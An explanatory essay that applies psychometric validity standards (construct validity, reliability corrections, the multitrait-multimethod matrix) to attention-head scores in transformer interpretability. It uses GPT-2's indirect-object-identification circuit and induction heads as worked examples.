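# Do attention-head scores measure what interpretability researchers say they measure?

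## Attention heads, the scores given to them and the claims drawn from them

An attention head is one of the parallel units in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, that move information from earlier tokens of a text to the current one. A small model has about a hundred heads and a large one has thousands. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how these networks produce their outputs, often give each head a score and then a label for its job, such as "induction head", "name mover" or "bias head". The score might be the head's average attention to a certain position, or the change in the model's answer when a researcher disables the head. It comes from one procedure on one set of prompts, but people usually read the label as holding well beyond those prompts.

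### How a transformer arrives at the next token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The vector at each position is therefore a running sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only route by which later layers receive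 what earlier ones computed.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a raw score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits are meaningful. If the logit of "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit of "John", the model gives "Mary" about 20 times (*e*³) the probability of "John".

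Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, and an attention block made up of several heads. Only the heads move information between positions, and each head's computation has two parts.

The query-key part settles where the head looks. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one, multiplies the query with each key, and puts the products through a softmax. This yields one weight per position, and the weights add up to one. They form the head's attention pattern. The value-output part settles what the head copies. The head multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix, adds up the results in proportion to the weights, and writes the total into the residual stream at the current position:

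output = a₁·x₁W + a₂·x₂W + … + aₙ·xₙW

Here the x's are the vectors at the n positions, the a's are the attention weights and W is the head's value-output matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that which position a head copies from is separate from what it copies. This matters for any score that uses attention alone, because a head can put nearly all its attention on one token and still write almost nothing if W shrinks that token's vector, or write something that depends little on which token it was.

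### Three families of score

Attention-pattern scores measure which tokens a head attends to. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. They averaged each head's attention from a token to the token just before it (a previous-token score), to its own earlier occurrence (a duplicate-token score), and to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (an induction score, or prefix-matching score). These scores take little compute and are easy to picture, but they don't measure the value-output part. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the evidence that made researchers wary of them. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could lead to the same predictions,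 and Michel and colleagues found that removing the heads with the highest average attention did not necessarily do the most damage.

Researchers get intervention scores by changing a head and measuring the effect on the model's output. In ablation, they remove the head's contribution, most simply by setting it to zero. But zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and switched to the head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name appears twice but keeps the information that the head is writing a name. Activation patching replaces the head's output with its output from a run on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over ablation because it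 is more targeted. If a model is completing "The Colosseum is in", ablating a component will worsen the completion whether the component handles the landmark, the English language or the sentence structure. Patching in the component's activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

Direct logit attribution measures what a head adds to the answer directly, without passing through later components. Since the final vector is a sum, its logits are a sum too, and a researcher can multiply one head's output by the unembedding column for "Mary" to get that head's share of the logit. One run of the model yields this figure for every head. Researchers still use the method. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), for example, splits each logit by layer, head and source token. But a head that works by redirecting the attention of other heads will score near zero,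 however much the answer depends on it. The calculation also assumes that whatever a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which later components erase what earlier ones wrote, making the attribution misleading.

### A patching experiment in three runs

The standard test case for these methods is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct answer becomes "John".

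1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the original sentence and stores the output of every head.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it the altered sentence and notes the logits of the two names.
3. In the patched run, the researcher gives it the altered sentence again, but overwrites the output of one head with the stored output from the clean run and lets the later layers recompute.

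The score is the share of the clean behaviour that the patch brings back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Mary" leads "John" by 4 logits in the clean run and trails by 4 in the corrupted run, and that after the patch it trails by only 2. Then

effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (−2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.25

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. A negative score means the head's clean output pushes the model further from "Mary". The researcher repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads and averages each head's score over many sentences. Zhang and Nanda used 500 sentences and counted a head as detected when its effect was two standard deviations from the mean.

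The score reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts contain the same two names, and one name appears twice in each. A head that only signals that some name should come next writes the same output in both runs, so it scores zero even if the model could not do the task without it. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result supports claims only about the prompts used. The researcher must also choose whether to measure the answer in logits or probability, how to corrupt the prompt, and whether to patch clean activations into the corrupted run, as in these three steps, or the reverse.

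### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used these tools to work out how GPT-2 small does the task. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and scored the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time. They worked backwards from the output to find the heads responsible, mainly using path patching, a variant that lets the change travel only along chosen routes through the network. In their account, 26 of the model's 144 heads work together to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. (Their own figure of 1.1 per cent counts each head separately at each token position.) The table numbers heads by layer and then by place in the layer, both starting from zero.

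| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
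| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when a researcher disables the name movers |

The evidence for these labels is uneven, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It is strongest for the name movers. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in its direction (a correlation above 0.81). When Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a single name, the heads' matrices put that name among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. They skipped some checks of the weights for the duplicate-token and induction heads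 for lack of time. They selected the eight backup heads using a 2 per cent cut-off that they call arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble name movers.

The circuit as a whole keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference when every other head is fixed at its average output. The account is incomplete, because a targeted search found sets of circuit heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 logits. The task remains a common test bed; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

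### Four claims that a score can serve

Researchers use head scores to support statements of very different strength. Take head 9.9, one of the name movers.

- A pattern claim describes what the head does on given inputs: on IOI sentences, head 9.9 attends mostly to the indirect object.
- An effect claim describes what happens to a given output when someone changes the head: replacing the output of head 9.9 on these sentences shrinks the lead of "Mary" over "John".
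- A function claim gives the head a job: head 9.9 moves names.
- An ability claim uses heads to explain something the model can do in general. It might run: heads like 9.9 are how language models keep track of who did what to whom. Wang and colleagues did not go this far.

None of these claims follows automatically from the one before. For example, heads 5.5 and 6.9, two induction heads in the IOI circuit, are among the five with the highest induction scores on random tokens. They also raise the logit of the token that would continue the repetition, so by the usual definition their function is to continue repeated sequences. In the IOI circuit, however, their output gives the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John". The pattern claim is true in both settings, but someone who knew only the label "induction head" would guess wrong about what these heads contribute to the IOI task.

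A single paper can make all four claims. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) planted a short sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asked the model a question that the needle answers. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that receive the head's highest attention when the model produces the same token. They ran about 600 such tests on each model and called a head a retrieval head if it scored above 0.1, which only 3 to 6 per cent of heads did. So far this is a pattern claim, because the score only measures whether a head was attending to the right token when the model produced it. A head could do that without contributing anything to the output.

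Next they masked the top 50 retrieval heads, and every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Masking 50 random heads did much less harm. This is good evidence for an effect claim about the 50 heads together, but not about each one. They make a function claim by calling the heads "retrieval heads" and describing them as implementing a "conditional retrieval algorithm". They make an ability claim in the title and in the statement that the activation of retrieval heads explains whether an output is factual or hallucinated.

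*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* also reports tests beyond needle-in-a-haystack retrieval. Masking retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2 and 23.1 per cent and hurt step-by-step reasoning, but it made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training. "Factuality" in the title therefore means faithfulness to a supplied text, which is much narrower than the word suggests. The paper also reports that when the model hallucinated, these heads were mostly attending to the first token. This correlation does not by itself show that the heads' inactivity caused the hallucination. A later paper by other researchers, *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), uses the retrieval score to choose which heads to optimise.

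Claims that go beyond the evidence in this way seem to be common. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They separated observation (a pattern goes with a behaviour) from intervention (a change to the component changes the behaviour), and placed verbs such as "computes" and "performs" at a third, higher level that neither attention patterns nor ordinary patching can support. By their count, 53.5 per cent of the claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports, and 12.4 per cent used wording from the highest level when the evidence was only observational.

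The figure is rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the grading with some human checking, and the same model gave 41.9 per cent when Joshi and colleagues ran it again through a fixed automated procedure. Excusing phrases that may be conventional, such as "the circuit", lowers the original count to 47 per cent. Joshi and colleagues also warn against reading the figure as a verdict on the findings, since it measures wording and a claim too strong for its method may still be true. Several independent groups have replicated the results of one paper used to calibrate the grading, even though that paper described them in terms too strong for its method. To find out whether a particular head deserves its label, someone has to test the link between the score and the claim.

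## What psychometrics requires of a measurement

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They might score a person's answers to a questionnaire and call the score "anxiety", but they can't observe anxiety directly to check. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, has standards for deciding when such a label is justified. Most of these standards go back to two papers from the 1950s.

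### Constructs and the predictions around them

Some tests need no theory because their users care only about prediction. An employer who asks job applicants to move blocks around, for example, wants to know only whether the scores predict who will do the job well. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed the harder case of measuring an attribute for which the tester has no fully trustworthy measure. They called such an attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct.

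Their example is a test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) That figure needs no defence until somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, since X might just as well measure academic ambition. So the psychologist looks further and finds that X correlates 0.45 with how tense a student's friends think he is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make it implausible that X measures ambition.

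Cronbach and Meehl called the web of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs its "nomological network". A construct has only as much meaning as its network gives it, and confidence grows with the number and variety of predictions that come true. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. The investigator may revise the theory, but must then collect new data to test the revision.

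*Philosophy of Science*, a page on the Mechanistic Validity website, which adapts these ideas to neural networks, treats "induction head" as a well-connected construct. The label predicts an attention pattern, a dependence on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, an ability to continue repeated sequences, and a sudden change in the model's loss during training. Researchers can check each prediction separately. A label supported only by the patching experiment that produced it has no such connections and only redescribes that experiment's result.

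Two smaller points in the 1955 paper apply directly to attention heads. First, the criterion used to check a test may be no more accurate than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, and point out that the psychiatrists are also guessing from a few behaviours. Interpretability researchers tend to check a head's attention pattern against the effect of disabling the head, and treat that effect as the truth. If the two disagree, either could be wrong. Second, researchers must mean the same thing by a term. If one uses "induction head" for an attention pattern and another uses it for a contribution to the output, a head that has the right pattern but contributes nothing to the output will confirm the label for the first researcher and refute it for the second.

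### What validity is a property of

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick built a theory of validity on this idea in his 1989 chapter *Validity*, and it became the official position of the American profession. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by AERA, APA and NCME, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this view, the prefix-matching score can be called valid or invalid only for a particular use, and each use needs its own evidence. The score may be valid for finding heads that attend to the token after an earlier match but not for finding heads that explain few-shot learning.

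Messick also named two ways an interpretation can go wrong. A measure may cover too little of the construct, as when a researcher scores heads on random tokens and then makes claims about ordinary prose. It may also pick up something outside the construct, as when zero ablation removes both the information under study and a constant that later layers need.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a valid test of an attribute requires only that the attribute exists and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. On their account, correlations with other tests may be evidence of validity but don't constitute it, so no pattern of correlations can make a test valid if the attribute doesn't exist.

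The causal definition is easier to apply to attention heads than to people, because the researcher has all the weights, whereas a psychologist can seldom trace the path from attribute to answer. For example, two heads with identical attention patterns get identical prefix-matching scores even if one of them writes nothing useful. The difference in performance doesn't affect the score, so the claim that the score measures how well a head continues repeated sequences fails in that case, however strongly the two are correlated. But the causal definition only states what would make a claim true, and gives little help in finding out whether it is. For that, researchers need the older tools, and they can easily adopt Messick's habit of writing down exactly which interpretation they are testing.

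### Reliability and two corrections

Psychometricians check whether a score is repeatable before asking what it measures. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from the true scores, so at a reliability of 0.5, half the variance comes from error. Reliability is often estimated by splitting the test in half and correlating the scores on the two halves. For attention heads, a researcher can divide the prompts into two sets, score all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on each set, and correlate the two lists. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar check on circuits. On one task, the overlap between halves was 77.5 per cent in one model and 22.4 per cent in another.

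Each half contains only half the prompts, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that. If r is the reliability now, then with k times as many prompts it should be

k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A split-half correlation of 0.60 therefore implies a reliability of 2 × 0.60 ÷ 1.60 = 0.75 for the full set. A researcher can also use the formula to work out how much data to collect. Raising the reliability from 0.60 to 0.90, for example, takes six times as many prompts. The formula applies only if the new prompts are of the same kind as the old ones. A score that depends on one sentence template will look more and more reliable as the researcher adds sentences built on that template.

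Unreliable scores also hide real relationships, since random error in either measure drags their correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman proposed a correction in 1904. If two measures correlate at r and have reliabilities r1 and r2, the estimated correlation between the true scores is

r ÷ √(r1·r2)

Suppose a head's attention score and its patching effect correlate at 0.45, with reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.75. Corrected for measurement noise, the correlation is 0.45 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.75) = 0.45 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.67. The noise made a fairly strong relationship look modest.

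The same correction can show that two scores measure nearly the same thing when their low correlation suggested distinct constructs. If the scores correlate at 0.45 and each has a reliability of 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.90. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. When a researcher computes both scores on the same prompts, an unusual batch of prompts can raise or lower both scores together, and the correction then enlarges a correlation that was already too high.

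A perfectly reliable score can measure the wrong thing. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) place reliability and validity on one scale. Both are agreement between measurements, made in ways as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske regarded every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A score on a questionnaire about honesty depends partly on honesty and partly on how the person deals with questionnaires. With one trait and one method nobody can separate the two influences. They therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each, to put all the correlations in one table, and to check four things:

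1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, with correlations clearly above zero. This is convergent validity.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

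The last three concern discriminant validity, the separation between measures of different things. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second, though it may seem too obvious to state.

In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on a word-association test. The ratings mostly reflected whether classmates thought well of a child. Similarly, when a researcher measured hunger and thirst in rats with an activity wheel, the two drives correlated at 0.87, about as highly as either did with itself on a retest. Hunger measured in the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box, which suggests that the wheel was largely measuring how much a rat runs.

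Campbell and Fiske set no numerical pass mark. The best data they could find were ratings of trainee clinical psychologists, in which self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at only 0.31 to 0.46 for the strongest traits. They judged these correlations against the comparison values, nearly all of which were lower. They also accepted that discriminant validity is never complete, because a researcher can only show that a measure differs from the other measures in the table.

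### An invented matrix for heads

Suppose a researcher wants to measure two constructs, induction and name moving, in the heads of one model. The attention-pattern method uses a prefix-matching score for induction and the average attention from the end of an IOI sentence to the correct name for name moving. The intervention method replaces a head's direct contribution to the output with its average contribution and measures how far the correct token's logit falls. It uses repeated random tokens for induction and IOI sentences for name moving. Removing the whole head on IOI sentences would be a poor choice, because induction heads also help with that task indirectly. The numbers in the table are invented. Reliabilities are in round brackets, and correlations between two methods for the same construct are in bold.

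| | Induction, pattern | Name moving, pattern | Induction, intervention | Name moving, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, pattern | (0.95) | | | |
| Name moving, pattern | 0.20 | (0.90) | | |
| Induction, intervention | **0.66** | 0.14 | (0.80) | |
| Name moving, intervention | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.24 | (0.75) |

This result passes the first three checks. The fourth can't be applied because it compares patterns of relationships between constructs, and two constructs have only one relationship. The next table, also invented, averages the correlations of each kind and compares this result with three that fail in different ways.

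| Average correlation | Pass | Shared-method artefact | No convergence | One general property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same construct, different methods | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Different constructs, same method | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Different constructs, different methods | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.62 |

In the artefact column, a head's score depends more on the method than on what the researcher meant to measure, as with the rats in the wheel. A paper that reported only the 0.28, with a significance test, could present it as support. In the third column the two methods don't agree, so the attention pattern doesn't indicate what the head contributes.

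The last column is the most deceptive because the methods agree very well, but scores for different constructs also correlate with each other. Mechanistic Validity's *F04 — Discriminant Validity* suggests one possible cause in attention heads, which is that a score may reflect the size of a head's weights and have little to do with the task. A researcher who studied only induction would never discover this, because detecting it requires measuring a second construct. Published measurements of induction heads and function-vector heads can be used to fill in a real table like this one.

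### From people to heads

Psychometricians designed these tools for samples of people, where one person's score doesn't depend on another's. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small are all the heads the model has, rather than a sample, and they work together, so disabling a name mover changes a backup head's effect. A significance test that treats the heads as 144 independent cases will therefore overstate the evidence. A correlation across one model's heads may not hold in another model. It also can't confirm the label of any single head, because a score can sort heads well in general and still be wrong about head 9.9.

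Most heads score near zero on most tasks, so two measures can correlate across all heads even when they rank the active heads in opposite orders. Suppose 140 heads score zero on both measures, and the other four score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the first and 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the second. The Pearson correlation across all 144 heads is 0.66, which reflects only the gap between the four active heads and the 140 inactive ones.

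Switching to rank (Spearman) correlation causes the opposite problem. If two measures agree on the top four heads and their order, but tiny random differences decide the ranks of the other 140, the rank correlation averages only about 0.08. Dropping the inactive heads doesn't solve this either, since Campbell and Fiske warn that narrowing the range of scores lowers correlations. A researcher would do better to plot the scores and report how much the measures' top heads overlap alongside any correlation.

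Methods that look different may also share a bias. Ablation and activation patching both depend on replacing a head's output, and two gradient-based scores both assume that effects add linearly. Agreement between such methods may come from the shared bias, as it can with two questionnaires. *Mechanistic Validity* also warns of pipelines that feed one method's output into the other, which makes agreement automatic. An attention pattern and an intervention have less in common, though researchers usually compute both on the same prompts.

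Interpretability researchers can, however, run experiments that psychologists cannot. Cronbach and Meehl rated experimental intervention above retesting as evidence, but their most drastic example was a comparison of maze scores in patients who had had brain surgery. A researcher with a language model can change one head, leave everything else alone, and repeat the experiment a thousand times. Researchers can also write a small program and convert it into the weights of a transformer, so that they know in advance which heads do what. This gives them a trustworthy standard for checking a score, and it was the lack of such a standard that made construct validity necessary.

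Studies of this kind have already found problems. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six circuits from earlier papers. Those that researchers had hard-coded into a model met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made controlled edits to previously identified circuits, including the IOI circuit, and to benchmark circuits with known mechanisms. They found that the standard intervention-based score can rank one circuit above another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. They attribute this to replacing everything outside the circuit, which changes the conditions under which the circuit operates. Testing a score on a known mechanism can therefore show that the score is bad, but passing the test is weaker evidence that it is good,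 because hand-built circuits are tidier than those that training produces.

### The matrix applied to 56 benchmarks

The largest recent trial of Campbell and Fiske's method in AI was on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as bias. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, ranked the models on each benchmark, and correlated the rankings. The benchmarks were not designed to cross every concept with every method, so they compared averages across groups. They examined method effects only in smaller subsets of benchmarks that tested the same concept in more than one format.

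Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since their rankings often correlated as strongly across concepts as within them. Sometimes two benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, correlated more strongly than two that shared a concept. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used measure of social bias, correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias figure that companies report when they release a model.

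Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between two bias benchmarks may mean that one is bad, or that their designers meant different things by "bias". High correlations between capability benchmarks don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to be better at everything, so high correlations would be expected even if the two abilities were distinct. Campbell and Fiske met the same difficulty in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, and concluded that such a general factor has no clear interpretation until someone adds more varied traits and methods. Differences in the size of attention heads' outputs may likewise produce high correlations between head scores that measure different things.

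### Cut-offs for circuits

The fullest attempt to apply these standards to heads and circuits is Mechanistic Validity, the website mentioned earlier. Its pages name no author or institution, so readers can judge its recommendations only by their arguments. It sorts the evidence for a claim under five kinds of validity (construct, internal, external, measurement and interpretive) and treats a claim as no stronger than its weakest part. Its *Case Study* applies the scheme to the IOI circuit and rates the circuit's construct validity as partial, with task specificity the weakest point.

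The site also sets numerical cut-offs. The reliability and baseline figures come from Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* (2026), the overlap figure from its *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity*, and the rank correlations from its *F03 — Convergent Validity*.

| Quantity | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Reliability across two samples of prompts | At least 0.7 |
| Gain over a random baseline | More than 0.10 |
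| Overlap between two methods' lists of heads (heads on both lists ÷ heads on either) | At least 0.5 |
| Rank correlation between two methods' scores | Above 0.8 strong, below 0.5 weak |
| Discriminant ratio (1 − correlation across tasks ÷ correlation across methods) | Above 0.5 good |

These numbers are conventions. The site takes its reliability thresholds from a 1978 textbook and acknowledges that they "are not universal laws". Psychology's own cut-offs are conventions too. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives 0.85 as the customary ceiling for a ratio that compares correlations between scales with correlations within them. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) objects that even the criteria a measure must meet are unclear.

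Several of the cut-offs would mislead anyone who applied them mechanically. If two methods agreed perfectly on the four active heads in the earlier example but disagreed at random about the rest, they would count as weakly related by rank correlation and as identical by overlap of the top four. The discriminant ratio is a good 0.7 when the two methods correlate at 0.10 and the two tasks at 0.03, although the methods then barely agree. One page also describes a reliability below 0.7 as more noise than signal, which by the site's own formula is true only below 0.5. The site also requires correlations between different circuits to be higher when the method is the same than when it differs. Campbell and Fiske did not require this, and a matrix with no method effect at all, the best possible result, would fail the test.

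In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) notes that comparing correlations gives no principled threshold for when a violation is serious, and instead tests whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than a named outcome it should not predict. Applied to an admissions algorithm, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but not race. A researcher could test a head score in a similar way, by choosing another task in advance and checking whether the score predicts a head's effect on induction better than it predicts the head's effect on that task.

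The website's most useful result may be one that failed the website's own standard. Its builders looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in two ways, by inspecting the weights and by attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. The overlap between the two resulting lists was about zero. They suggest that one method may be flawed, that the two methods may detect different real properties, or that "the circuit for subject-verb agreement" may be too vague to pick out one thing. Campbell and Fiske listed similar explanations in 1959 for cases where two methods of measuring a trait disagree. They added that such a failure may lead to a better concept and doesn't require abandoning the test.

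## The prefix-matching score and induction heads

Induction heads are the best-studied kind of attention head, so they are a fair first test of whether a score supports a label. An induction head continues sequences that have already occurred in a text. If "Okafor" came after "Dr" earlier, the head makes "Okafor" more likely the next time "Dr" appears. To do this, it has to attend to the token that followed the earlier "Dr" and then copy that token into the prediction. The prefix-matching score measures how much the head attends to that token, but not whether the head copies it.

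### Calculating the score

For a random sequence of N tokens given twice, the score is the head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give a formula equivalent to

score = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] ÷ (N − 1)

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j.

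Take the four tokens "cup red nine frog", repeated once to make eight positions. With invented attention weights, the calculation for one head looks like this:

| Current token | Position | Token it should attend to | Position | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | red | 2 | 0.80 |
| red | 6 | nine | 3 | 0.70 |
| nine | 7 | frog | 4 | 0.60 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.70. The formula excludes the final "frog" because the token after its first occurrence belongs to the second copy.

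A head that spreads its attention evenly over every position so far still scores above zero. It would put 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 on the three targets and score 0.17. On a sequence of 1,000 tokens repeated once, the same head would score about 0.0007.

### The original claim about in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the score standard in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They defined an induction head as one that shows both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. A head copies when its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They scored copying separately, by converting the head's output into logits, keeping only those it raised above the average, and calculating how much of the increase went to the attended token. The result runs from −1 to 1.

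(Anyone who reimplements the prefix-matching score from their appendix should beware of a slip. It describes the target as the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats", which is the wrong side. The main text makes clear that they meant the token after.)

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it as the difference between the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. They tracked this gap and the head scores through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. For about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, the gap was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, which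 corresponds to giving the later token roughly one and a half times the probability of the earlier one. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. One-layer models never formed such heads, and their in-context learning never improved much.

Olsson and colleagues also intervened, because two things that happen together may have a common cause. They changed the architecture so that each position's key could include some of the previous position's key, which lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then also showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. They also removed heads one at a time in the small models. In those without feed-forward blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. This ablation held later heads' attention patterns fixed, so it leaves out any effect a head has by changing where later heads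 attend.

They graded their own evidence, and the grades fall as the models become larger and the claim stronger:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

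They ran no ablations on the large models. Each one's training had only about 15 snapshots, so the coincidence in timing is much less striking there. They also acknowledge that models may instead be learning at this point to combine heads from different layers in general, which would make induction possible along with other mechanisms that nobody has scored.

The measure of in-context learning is also flawed. After the jump, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same in a two-layer model as in the one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found this strange, and explain that large models gain most of their advantage in the first few tokens. Because the measure can't separate those two models, it misses much of what people usually mean by in-context learning, which is picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Later papers mostly test this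 ability, known as few-shot learning, and also call it in-context learning.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

Researchers were arguing about whether attention is good evidence of how a model makes its predictions before induction heads had a name. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in small text classifiers often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different attention patterns could give the same predictions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that year that altering the weights for one example at a time proves little, because a trained model's parts have adapted to one another. They trained whole models to reach the same predictions with different attention, and how well this worked depended on the dataset. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation.

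This dispute doesn't affect the prefix-matching score as long as researchers use it only to describe where a head attends. The label "induction head" also implies that the head copies, and a head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues describe a head that helps to translate between English, French and German. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying. A head that repeats earlier text scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Ranking the two by prefix matching alone would make the translation head the better induction head. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the translation head's output before it affects the prediction. In models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores.

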